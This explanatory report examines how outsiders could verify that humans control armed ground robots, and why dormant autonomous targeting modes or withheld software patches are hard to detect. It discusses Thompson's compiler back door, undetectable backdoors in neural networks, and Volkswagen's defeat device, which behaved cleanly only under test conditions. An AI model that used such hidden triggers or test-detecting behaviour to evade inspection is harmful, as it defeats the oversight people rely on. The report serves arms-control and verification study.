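# Verifying human control of armed ground robots and the problem of dormant autonomy patches

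## Armed ground robots and the claim that a human decides

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle that carries a weapon. Military sources usually call it an unmanned ground vehicle, or UGV, a term that also covers the much larger number of vehicles that only haul supplies. The French army had a remote-controlled armed vehicle, the "Schneider Crocodile", as early as the First World War (Noone, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, 2026), but such machines became common only with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

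States that field armed ground robots often say that a human decides when the robots fire. Anyone outside the army has little evidence for judging this claim. The same vehicle can often fire in response to either a remote command or its own computer's output, and the only difference may be software that is switched off or not yet loaded.

### What the vehicle consists of, and how one shot happens

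In August 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry described a fairly typical armed ground robot, as reported in *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles* (Censor.NET, 2026). It has a four-wheel chassis with airless tyres, a protected hull and a weapon mount that holds two rifles side by side. The mount also fits other wheeled and tracked vehicles, so a supply robot and an armed one can differ only in what is mounted on top.

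The other parts are harder to see from outside. The sensors are cameras, often including a thermal one for night. An onboard computer handles the video and controls the motors. A radio or satellite terminal links the vehicle to the operator's console, a screen with hand controls somewhere behind the front line. According to Noone, the growing supply of Starlink terminals has given Ukrainian operators longer and steadier links than ordinary radio, and so has moved these vehicles from transport to combat.

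Remote operation means that a person at a distance drives the vehicle or fires its weapon over that link. Designs differ, but a remotely ordered shot goes roughly as follows. The onboard computer compresses the picture from the mount's camera and sends it to the console. The camera's low angle hides much of the ground, so a reconnaissance drone usually supplies a second view from overhead (Defence24, *28 robots for an assault?*, 2026). The operator turns the mount with a hand control, which sends commands over the link to the mount's motors. If the operator judges that a figure in a doorway is an enemy soldier, they put the aiming mark on the figure, release a safety and press fire. The onboard computer receives the command and sends a current to an actuator, a small electrical device that pulls the rifle's trigger.

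Most of the difficulty in checking these weapons comes from that last step. The actuator responds to a current from the onboard computer in the same way whether the computer is relaying an operator's message or running a program that has matched a shape in the video to a stored description of a target. The camera, motors and trigger mechanism also work equally well in both cases.

### Driving, targeting and the loop

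Autonomous driving means that the vehicle finds its own way, while autonomous targeting means that it selects and attacks a target without a human decision on that target. A robot can have either one without the other. It might drive itself to a trench and then wait for an operator to fire, or an operator might steer it by hand while software aims and shoots. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, does not treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it uses artificial intelligence to navigate, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

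For ground robots, driving is currently harder to automate than targeting. Even the latest machine vision struggles with the churned-up ground between the front lines, according to Noone. This is weak reassurance about targeting, because a robot that an operator has parked behind a wall to cover a road does not need to drive.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares three similar definitions of an autonomous weapon: the US Defense Department's, the ICRC's, and the June 2026 draft by the chair of the United Nations expert group in Geneva. All three depend on whether the weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention, but Sari observes that nobody has settled what "selecting" covers. An operator might tell a weapon to look for enemy vehicles of a certain kind, and the weapon might then find one and attack it. This could mean that the human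 and the machine selected the target together, since the human chose the category, or, on a narrower reading, that the machine alone selected it. A government could therefore say in good faith that humans select all its targets and mean only that humans choose the categories. In this report, a human decision on a target means a decision about the particular person or object that the weapon attacks.

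Soldiers and diplomats sort the possible arrangements by where the human stands:

- Human in the loop: the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen the target and ordered the attack.
- Human on the loop: the weapon can select and attack targets itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the weapon selects and attacks with nobody in a position to step in.

Outlook India notes that these working labels are not agreed legal categories. The boundary between the last two can also shift during a mission, because a person supervising over a radio link can stop the weapon only while the link works and there is time to react.

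### What armies use now

Most ground robots at the front are used for transport. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 missions in January 2026, 11,028 in April, 19,935 in July and 31,398 in October, according to *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026), published by the news site Слово и дело. The ten monthly counts from January to October add up to about 171,000. The ministry labels these logistics and evacuation missions and says it checked each one through DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield software.

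These figures come from a party to the war. The August total differs only slightly between UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (25,143) and the later series (25,136). The incentives matter more than such revisions. Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend them on equipment, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), which gives them a reason to record every mission and perhaps to overstate the number. The growth itself is easy to believe because by July the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots for the year, nearly twice the total for 2025, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

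The number of missions that involved a weapon is much less clear. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*, from April 2026, reports that the army carried out more than 9,000 missions in March with robots that bore explosives, machine guns or rockets. The ministry's total for March was 9,072, but it describes those missions as supply and evacuation runs, so the newspaper probably mislabelled the ministry's total. One specialised Ukrainian company, NC-13 of the 3rd Assault Brigade, told AFP that it alone had carried out over 100 attacks, according to TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*. That count includes attacks by robots that drive up to a position and explode. Armed missions are probably a small share of all missions, but the published series does not separate them.

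One of the two episodes that have drawn most of the attention is a claim by Ukrainian army officials that in late 2025 a single robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports the officials' claim and describes the robot as remote-controlled, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Holding out that long would be unusual, since Deccan Herald reports that most such robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds them.

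The other episode is an assault by 28 robots in late October 2026, and the details come from the opposing side. According to a Russian military channel cited by Defence24, 18 of the vehicles carried two disposable grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosive charges, and Russian drones stopped the attack. Axe (2026), in *Роботи замість піхоти*, calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind. Defence24 is more cautious, which seems right, because the Ukrainian command had not publicly confirmed the attack by 6 November and accounts differ on the date. Axe adds that the Russian video leaves it unclear whether any robot got close enough to attack. Viewers also cannot tell from a montage of drones striking vehicles who or what would have chosen the robots' targets.

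### What governments say, and what US policy requires

Ukrainian accounts nearly always describe these vehicles as remotely controlled. UNITED24 Media, for instance, describes a robot with a turret as a "remotely operated assault unit". American officials have made broader statements. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". On the same day the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Both statements appear in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

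The official did not say which decisions count as critical. The US Navy has operated the Phalanx gun since 1980, and Sari describes it as searching for, tracking and engaging incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. The claim about AI technologies therefore holds only if that term excludes older kinds of automation. The timing of the statement was also awkward, because Bloomberg had just revealed that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a human on the loop.

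U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the governing directive, 3000.09, contains no general requirement for a human in the loop, though many people believe that US policy does require one. Osborn, in *Robots engaged in “direct fire” missions when directed by human decision-makers*, repeats this belief in an account of an older US Army trial, in which robots fired only when humans in control vehicles directed them. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who sets an area, a time window and a type of target, and then lets the weapon choose within them, has exercised judgment over the use of force even though nobody has decided on the particular target. The directive clearly allows for this, since one of its tests is whether a weapon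 completes its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters on its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

The directive does require review, including for robots that can fire in more than one way. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The same two rounds of approval apply when a developer turns an existing non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Exceptions include certain supervised defences against incoming attacks, and semi-autonomous weapons "without any modes of operation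 in which they are intended to function" autonomously. Officials must document that a weapon qualifies for an exception, but the text refers to what they intend the weapon to do, which may differ from what it could do.

An American robot with an autonomous targeting mode would therefore be permissible once the required officials had approved it. If everyone followed the rules, there would be a written record, though outsiders might not see it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) recounts that, when the 2023 version of the directive was new, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and that only doctrine and policy keep them classed as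 semi-autonomous.

The text may also change soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement appears to have been published by early November, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to what US policy requires.

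### Three different claims

The assurance that a human controls the weapon can mean at least three things:

1. No autonomous targeting mode exists in this weapon.
2. Such a mode exists, but it is off.
3. A human ordered this particular attack.

Official statements do not consistently distinguish what the weapons can do from how they are used. The phrase "do not autonomously select or strike targets" could mean that the weapons lack the ability, or that they have it and nobody uses it.

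To show that no autonomous targeting mode exists, a state would have to account for all the software in the vehicle, because a targeting program can be inside code that does something else. Even a perfect search would cover only the software installed at the time. A state might prepare a software update that would enable autonomous targeting but not install it (a *withheld patch*). Every robot in the depot would then pass inspection, but the state could install the patch within the hour.

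Anyone who claims that a weapon's autonomous targeting mode is off concedes that the weapon can target autonomously. Autonomous targeting software that is installed in a weapon but switched off is a *dormant mode*. *Dormant autonomy* covers both dormant modes and withheld patches. Verifying that the mode is off requires evidence of each vehicle's settings for as long as the promise lasts, because a single check cannot show that the mode stays off afterward.

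The relevant evidence for whether a human ordered a given attack is the *engagement record*, which consists of the stored video, commands, times and identities that document that attack. A complete and accurate record could show whether a human ordered the attack even if the robot had a working autonomous mode, but only for that attack.

If a robot has no autonomous mode, then a human ordered every deliberate shot it fired, malfunctions aside. But a thousand shots fired on human orders do not rule out a dormant mode that the army is saving for a larger war. Ukraine's long record of remote operation is decent evidence of how its soldiers have fought so far, but much weaker evidence of what their vehicles could do after an update.

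### Verification and the cryptographic hash

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a state is keeping an obligation. The judging is usually the job of a *treaty body*, an international organisation that would inspect, hold data and investigate under an agreement. Engineers and lawyers use the word differently. Directive 3000.09 calls for "verification and validation" of software, which to engineers means testing that a system works as it should. Lawyers speak of target verification, the duty of those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective. A robot could pass both checks while the state that owns it was breaking a promise about human control.

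Many proposals for checking such promises without exposing military secrets involve a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data of any length, such as a video file or a program. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the code is always 256 bits long. The same data always give the same code, but changing even one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a long video from its code, or to create a second file with the same code.

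Hashing lets a state commit itself to a file without showing it. Suppose an army stores the engagement record *x* of an attack, calculates its hash *H(x)* and gives only the hash to a treaty body that day. An investigator who later obtains a file *y* from the army can calculate *H(y)* and compare it with the stored hash. A match shows that the army has handed over the same file it held that day, but not that the file was accurate. If someone forged the operator's command before calculating the hash, the hashes will still match.

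## Why a dormant targeting mode is hard to rule out

### One condition in the firing software

A remotely operated robot may already do most of what an autonomous one would have to do. Software can detect people and vehicles in the video and outline them for the operator, track them as they move, and aim the rifle at where a target will be when the bullet arrives. The operator still has to press fire. An army might want these functions solely because they help a tired operator with a small screen and an unreliable connection.

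What makes such a weapon remote or autonomous is the rule for when the onboard computer sends a current to the trigger. In a purely remote weapon the rule could be as short as this:

*fire = S and H*

Here *S* means that the safety is off and *H* means that a valid order from a human operator has arrived. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs a slightly longer rule:

*fire = S and (H or (A and M))*

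*M* means that something in the video matches a stored description of a target, and *A* is the setting that turns the autonomous mode on. When *A* is off, "*A and M*" is false, so the second rule gives the same result as the first for every possible picture and order. Someone could watch the robot for a year with *A* off and see only what a purely remote-controlled robot would do.

Real firing software is more complicated than this, and *M* stands in for most of the engineering, because telling a soldier from a farmer is difficult. That difficulty affects how well the mode would work in war, but the mode could exist even if it worked badly.

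Before armed ground robots were common, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making a weapon fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch" if it can already find, track and prioritise targets and needs only a "go" signal. They added that a remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only new software to become fully autonomous. Altmann (2024) made the same point in *Verification Is Possible*.

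### Three ways to keep the option

In the simplest case, the mode is installed but turned off. The vehicle holds the longer rule and whatever code calculates *M*, and *A* is set to "off". An inspector could find this code, at least in principle, because it takes up space in the vehicle's memory.

A changed setting is harder to recognise. Suppose the firing software treats an operator's approval as valid for one target and for five seconds, so that a brief loss of the link does not cancel a shot. Both limits are stored in a settings file. If someone changes them to "any target in this sector" and "twelve hours", a single approval in the morning covers every target the robot fires at in that sector until evening. A programmer would not label any part of this software an autonomous mode. An inspector who found the two settings would see that they had an innocent purpose and, on the day of the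 visit, innocent values.

If the patch is withheld, the vehicle contains only the short rule, so inspecting the vehicle can't reveal the patch. The vehicle only has to be able to accept updates, and nearly every military robot can, because armies need to fix faults and adapt to jamming. Evidence of a withheld patch would have to come from the people who wrote it, the places where they tested it or the computers that store it.

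Most of the obstacles below concern how hard it is to find something that is on the vehicle. They don't apply when a state withholds a patch, because the patch isn't on the vehicle to be found.

### Weapons with selectable modes

None of this requires exotic engineering, and some well-known weapons have had a choice of modes for decades.

The Phalanx naval gun is the plainest example of a weapon whose relation to its operator depends on a setting. Its crew can let it engage incoming missiles by itself, require an operator to authorise fire, or leave it on standby. Altmann lists it among the close-in defences "with an automatic mode", which he would exempt from a ban. When two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, the ship's Phalanx was on standby. From another ship, the gun would have looked much the same in any of these modes. The US Navy has never hidden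 the automatic mode, so the Phalanx is not a case of dormant autonomy.

Accounts conflict on whether the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for South Korea's border with the North, could fire without a human decision. Jean Kumagai reported in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that, according to a Samsung engineer, a human should decide whether to shoot, but that the gun also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself. In 2010, when South Korea was trying out sentry guns at the border, a company spokesman told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the guns could detect intruders automatically but could not fire automatically.

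Both accounts could be true, since the company may have removed the mode after 2007 or left it out of the guns at the border. The spokesman may also have been describing a rule of use as if it were a technical limit. No public evidence seems to settle the matter, even though it concerns a single model of a widely publicised weapon whose manufacturer talked to reporters.

Robert Testa, then technical lead of the US Army's Remote Weapons Branch at Picatinny Arsenal, made the most direct statement about ground vehicles. He said that his team "can easily enable" the remote weapon stations of the time to "aim and engage targets autonomously". These stations are motorised gun mounts with cameras that a soldier operates from inside the vehicle or from farther away. His remark appears in *Army Studies Challenges of Remote Lethality*, an undated article on the Mobility Engineering website. The latest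 event in the article is an experiment in November 2013, so the remark is probably more than ten years old.

Testa gave two reasons for not doing it. Army doctrine required real-time human supervision of the gun, and the sensors and processors of the day gave "little or no assurance to what was engaged". A government can change doctrine, and the technical limit affects only how accurately the weapon chooses targets. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, which weakens the second reason, but it is hard for outsiders to judge by how much when the camera is muddy and half a metre above the ground.

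### Reading the code would reveal secrets

The obvious way to look for a dormant targeting mode is to read the robot's software. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that armies would resist this because code shows an inspector the design itself, while a look at a circuit board reveals little about its design without time and equipment.

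Inspecting an armed robot's code would expose military secrets as well as commercial ones. An enemy could learn from the targeting aids which vehicles the software recognises and, with some study, which camouflage defeats it. The communication code would help an enemy jam the link, and any ordinary programming mistake could become a way to take over the robot. A state could reasonably refuse such an inspection even if it were complying, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

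A partial inspection of a robot's software seems unable to rule out a dormant targeting mode, because the unread part could contain it. Mittelsteadt reports that many experts therefore think verification requires access to all of a system's software. He disagrees, and proposes that inspectors examine only the parts that control the weapon and the commands that reach them. But he concedes that the parts of current systems are highly interconnected, so the experts' assumption is roughly right for robots that weren't designed with inspection in mind.

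### The code that people read and the code that runs

Suppose a state gives inspectors access to everything. Programmers write software as *source code*, text that other programmers can read. A program called a *compiler* translates it into *machine code*, the numbers that the processor carries out as instructions. Inspectors would prefer to read the source code, but the robot runs the machine code. The crudest way to cheat is to show the inspectors one program and load a different one onto the robot.

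A much subtler way is possible, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, demonstrated in his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described hiding a back door in the Unix login program, which checks users' passwords. The method has three steps:

1. He changed the compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler translated the login program, it added an instruction to accept a password that Thompson knew. The source code of the login program stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change.
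2. He added a second change, which took effect when the compiler translated a new copy of itself. It inserted both changes into the copy. (Compiler authors usually write a compiler in the language that it translates, so each version translates the next.)
3. He translated this altered compiler once, installed the result, and deleted both changes from the source code.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean. But whenever anyone used the installed compiler to build a new one from that clean source code, the new compiler contained the back door again. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who run untrusted code, and that the same trick would be even harder to detect in a program closer to the hardware.

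In a robot, the firing software would take the place of the login program, and a hidden condition for firing without an order would take the place of the secret password. Inspectors could read every line the state's programmers wrote and find only the short rule.

David Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a way to detect the trick from the lecture. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. The checker then compares the final output bit by bit with the suspect compiler, and a difference would expose the trick. But this requires a second compiler that the same people have not tampered with, all the source code, and a build process that gives identical results every time. A state would have to provide these for software it considers secret. Even then, the comparison would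 check the compiler but not the processor's built-in code.

### No procedure works for every program

A theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out an automatic checker that can always tell whether a robot's software lets it fire without an order. Such a checker would help because it could report only "can fire without an order" or "cannot", so inspectors would not have to see the code and the state could keep its secrets.

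Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and in a finite time, whether that program has the property.

No checker can determine, for every firing program, whether it can fire without a valid order. If such a checker existed, it could also be used to determine whether any program *q* eventually stops. For any *q*, one could write a firing program *p* that fires at once if a valid order arrives, and otherwise runs *q* to its end and then fires. This *p* can fire without an order exactly when *q* eventually stops, so checking *p* would show whether *q* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

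The theorem rules out a single procedure that succeeds on all programs. It is still possible to prove something about one particular program, especially a small one written to be easy to check. In 2009 a group in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, and a computer checked each step. The theorem also doesn't apply to checkers that sometimes return "unknown", as many useful ones do, or to properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction.

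The theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A robot's computer has finite memory, so it has a finite number of states, and a checker could in principle go through them all. But one megabyte has 2 to the power of 8,388,608 possible states, so nobody could do this in practice.

The inspected state's freedom to choose the program is a bigger obstacle than the theorem. A state that wanted to prove its innocence could write firing software for which a proof is feasible, but one with something to hide would submit a large, tangled program for which every honest checker returns "unknown". It could truthfully say that most military software is also large and tangled.

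### Learned models

Detection software today usually relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called *weights*. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a large set of example pictures. The resulting file is a list of numbers, and no line in it defines which shapes count as a soldier. Mittelsteadt wrote in 2021 that not even the most talented engineers could decipher such software. Researchers have since learned to identify some of what happens inside these networks, but they cannot yet certify that a particular behaviour is absent.

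*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, suggests that it may never be possible to rule out a dormant targeting mode in some networks. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant a hidden response that outsiders cannot find in any practical amount of time by trying inputs. For certain simple kinds of network, the proof holds even if the outsiders can read every weight.

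How much this matters depends on whether the network's output controls the trigger directly. In the design above, the network only supplies *M*, and an ordinary written rule connects *M* to the trigger, so an inspector could ignore the weights and look for that rule. The presence of the network would prove nothing, since a remote operator benefits from the same detector. If instead the network's output goes straight to the trigger, there is no readable rule to find, and the opacity of the weights becomes the main problem.

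### Testing covers only the conditions that someone tried

Inspectors who cannot read the software could test the robot on a range by showing it targets and withholding the order to fire. If it fires, they know it can do so without an order. If it does not, they know only that it did not fire under those conditions.

The number of possible conditions is enormous. The number of possible images at just 640 by 480 pixels, in 256 shades of grey, has more than 700,000 digits. This is not usually a serious worry, because software that behaves well on a thousand varied images tends to behave well on similar ones. But that assumes the developers are not trying to defeat the test. If they are, they can make the bad behaviour depend on something that the testers will not happen to try.

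Car manufacturers used hidden modes to pass official tests for years, and Volkswagen is the best-documented case. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, but reducing them produces more soot, which wears out the car's filter. In official tests, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published schedule of speeds. According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, which the California Air Resources Board posted in September 2015, software in about 482,000 cars sold in the United States turned the full emission controls on only during such tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. US law calls such software a *defeat device*.

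Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the car recognised a test in *How They Did It* (2017). The engine computer measured the time since the car had first passed a certain speed and the distance it had covered. It compared these with stored pairs of curves, up to seven in later versions. Each pair marked the smallest and largest distance a car following a particular test schedule could have covered at each moment. The computer kept the clean settings as long as the car had stayed between the curves of at least one pair. Once the car had strayed outside each pair at least once, the computer ruled out a test and could switch to the dirtier settings.

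The software therefore ran the car cleanly by default. It only had to avoid classifying a test as a normal drive, so it did not need to identify tests with certainty. The opposite error merely made a few ordinary trips cleaner.

In the same study, Contag and colleagues report that the engine's documentation called the function a "customer-specific acoustic condition", which would hardly alarm someone reviewing the code. They found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the code and that Volkswagen then enabled it. Carmakers did this by entering particular values, according to UC San Diego, where some of the researchers worked. This is a real case of the changed setting in the robot example.

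Some cars apparently carried the function without using it. The researchers examined 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406. According to a summary in *How they did it* (2017), on the programmer's blog jmason.ie, only 333 of these had at least one active test profile, so the other 73 contained the code but had no profile switched on. The study's table lists six versions for the Amarok pickup truck from April 2013 as "deactivated". An inspector who drove one of those trucks would presumably not have detected the function, because it was inactive.

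### How Volkswagen was caught

*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a note for the US Congress, reports that neither of the two kinds of checks in the official system for cars already in use found a problem. Manufacturers tested their own cars, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory.

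The people who made the discovery were not looking for fraud. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019) of West Virginia University, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to measure diesel cars sold in America to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It hired a team from the university, which measured three cars between March and May 2013. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how the team drove the cars on ordinary roads in California with portable instruments on board, and took one on a further trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres. Two of the cars also went on rollers in a state laboratory, which allowed a comparison with the road results.

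On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, could meet its targets, so the limits were achievable.

The road measurements revealed a problem but did not identify its cause. Yacobucci reports that Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. Thiruvengadam's timeline dates the recall notice to December 2014. That month, some Passat software gained an extra check on the angle of the steering wheel, which helps to identify a test because a car on rollers does not need steering. Contag and colleagues note that California was already investigating by then. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only on 3 September 2015, after both agencies had demanded an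 explanation and more than two years after the road measurements.

Regulators responded quickly. One week after the public announcement, the EPA's letter to manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), warned that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions drivers could meet in normal use, in addition to the standard test schedules. California added new screening tests, and by early November CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* reported evidence of defeat devices in larger, 3-litre engines too.

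A test for forbidden behaviour works when the manufacturer cannot predict or recognise the test conditions, the product is in normal use, and an instrument measures the behaviour directly. It also helped that anyone could obtain a Volkswagen. Inspectors of armed robots could copy some of this by choosing vehicles at random from units in the field, varying the targets and terrain, and not announcing what they would try.

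But Volkswagen's deception was easier to detect than dormant autonomy would be, because the company benefited from the high-emission settings only if the cars ran on them every day, in public, for years. An autonomous targeting mode is useful in a war, and its owner loses little by leaving it off until then. Road tests could catch the cars because their emissions were too high in ordinary driving, but a robot with a dormant targeting mode behaves correctly even when nobody is watching.

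The trigger can also be far better hidden than Volkswagen's. The cars' software used speed, time and distance to detect a test, and testers could vary all three. A weapon could wait for a secret code from its headquarters. If the code has 128 bits, as many ordinary encryption keys do, a tester trying a billion codes a second would need about 10,000 billion billion years to try them all. Unpredictable tests are therefore hardly better than predictable ones at finding this kind of mode.

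Researchers did eventually find defeat devices by reading the software, which is evidence that a hidden mode can be found in machine code. Contag and colleagues worked without Bosch's source code, using machine code and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. In a conference talk, Domke and Burger describe examining the software of dozens of engine computers in a project that began in 2015. Courts often accepted that the suspicious logic they found was a defeat device.

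It took years, though, even under favourable conditions. The engine software was widely available, much of it from Volkswagen's own website for repair shops, and the investigators already knew what the misbehaviour looked like. Their automatic tool searched for code that compared distance with stored curves, and its authors acknowledge that it has limited ability to find defeat devices that work differently. A search for curves alone would have missed the device in the Fiat 500X, which the investigators found by hand. The car cleaned its exhaust filter system less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, and the standard European test lasted about 20 minutes.

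### A vehicle inspected today can be reloaded tomorrow

As Altmann and Mittelsteadt both point out, an army could load different software soon after even a perfect inspection.

Older kinds of arms control relied on hardware changing slowly. A country that has cut up its tanks needs months or years to replace them, so inspectors who return every year have a fair chance of noticing. A software update can take minutes and leave the vehicle looking the same. Inspectors could also visit only a fraction of a fleet as large as Ukraine's, and a clean result for one robot is weak evidence about another if units load their own software.

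A treaty cannot sensibly forbid updates, because crews need them to keep the radio link working under jamming, and a robot that nobody could update might soon be useless. Inspectors could record a hash of the approved software and compare it later, but any change to the software, legitimate or not, would change the hash, so someone would have to examine each new version. Between visits, inspectors would also need to know that the hash came from the software the robot was actually running.

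Gubrud and Altmann concluded that proving the absence of an autonomous option in software is "virtually impossible". That is somewhat too strong for an installed mode, though if anything too mild for a withheld patch. The engine researchers did find hidden modes, and a state that wrote its firing software to be checkable could prove a good deal about it. But the state would have to want to provide that proof, and it would still have to persuade others that it had no second version in reserve.

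## The view that states must take one another's word

If nobody can rule out a dormant mode or a withheld patch, states may have to rely on promises they cannot verify. Each could promise that humans will decide when its robots fire, and keep that promise as long as the others seem to be keeping theirs. People who think verification is infeasible disagree about whether such a promise is worth making. Some would make it because an imperfect restraint is better than none, while others would refuse because it might restrain only honest states.

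### An American commission that argued both ways

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the Commission called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It said legally binding limits would probably need effective verification, and asked the Defense and Energy departments to look for ways to reassure other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive operational details.

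Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that the Commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The Commission argued that a ban would deprive the United States and its allies of useful weapons, while promises from states such as Russia or China "likely would be empty ones".

The Commission did, however, recommend such a promise for nuclear weapons, with the United States, Russia and China each declaring that only humans may authorise a nuclear strike. It conceded that nobody could verify these declarations but thought they could still be stabilising, because a country has less reason to build a risky automatic launch system if it is confident that others are not building one. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they made no arrangement for verification.

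The two recommendations are compatible if a state gains much less from cheating on nuclear launch than on ground robots. An automatic nuclear launch system endangers its owner, since a false alarm could start a war that destroys both sides. A ground robot that fires without an order might shoot its own side's soldiers, but it would also keep fighting when jamming cuts the link to its operator.

### Why a promise might be worth having

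Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, takes the technical problem as seriously as the Commission did. In the chapter of *Army of None* (2018) on robotic weapons around the world, he discusses the conflicting reports about South Korea's sentry gun, and he too concludes that a government would find it hard to show outsiders what its weapons can do, even if it wanted to. In the chapter on home-built robots, he discusses a teenager in Connecticut who mounted a pistol on a small drone. Hobbyists can already obtain most of what a crude autonomous weapon needs, so an agreement could hardly work by keeping the technology scarce and would have to persuade those who have it to hold back.

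In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Megan Lamberth examined when states do hold back. They reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient times onward and concluded that an agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on its success. Governments broke binding treaties in both world wars and kept some informal understandings. Armies held back in wartime mainly because they feared the enemy would respond in kind. Formal inspections were not essential either, as long as each side could somehow observe what the other did.

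Defenders of unverified promises can also argue that a promise constrains a state from within, because most officers and engineers follow the rules they are given. If a state has promised that humans will decide each attack, anyone who wants an autonomous mode has to develop it in secret, with fewer people, less testing and no open training. Few soldiers will then have practised with the mode, and commanders will have little reason to trust it. This would not stop a determined government, but it could make cheating less useful. The argument is weaker where the army openly develops the same software as an aid for remote operators, because it can then do most of the testing without secrecy.

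### Openness can be dangerous too

States seldom agree to inspections, even when they distrust each other. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (*American Political Science Review*, 2020). Two rivals that both arm often spend a great deal of money and end up no safer than if they had both armed less. An agreement would leave both better off, but it needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, and the same monitoring can reveal a state's weaknesses to its rival. If no amount of monitoring is both sufficient and safe, the two sides keep arming.

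Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the Iraqi case, American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government that hides things from inspectors is concealing a forbidden weapon or protecting its leader from assassination.

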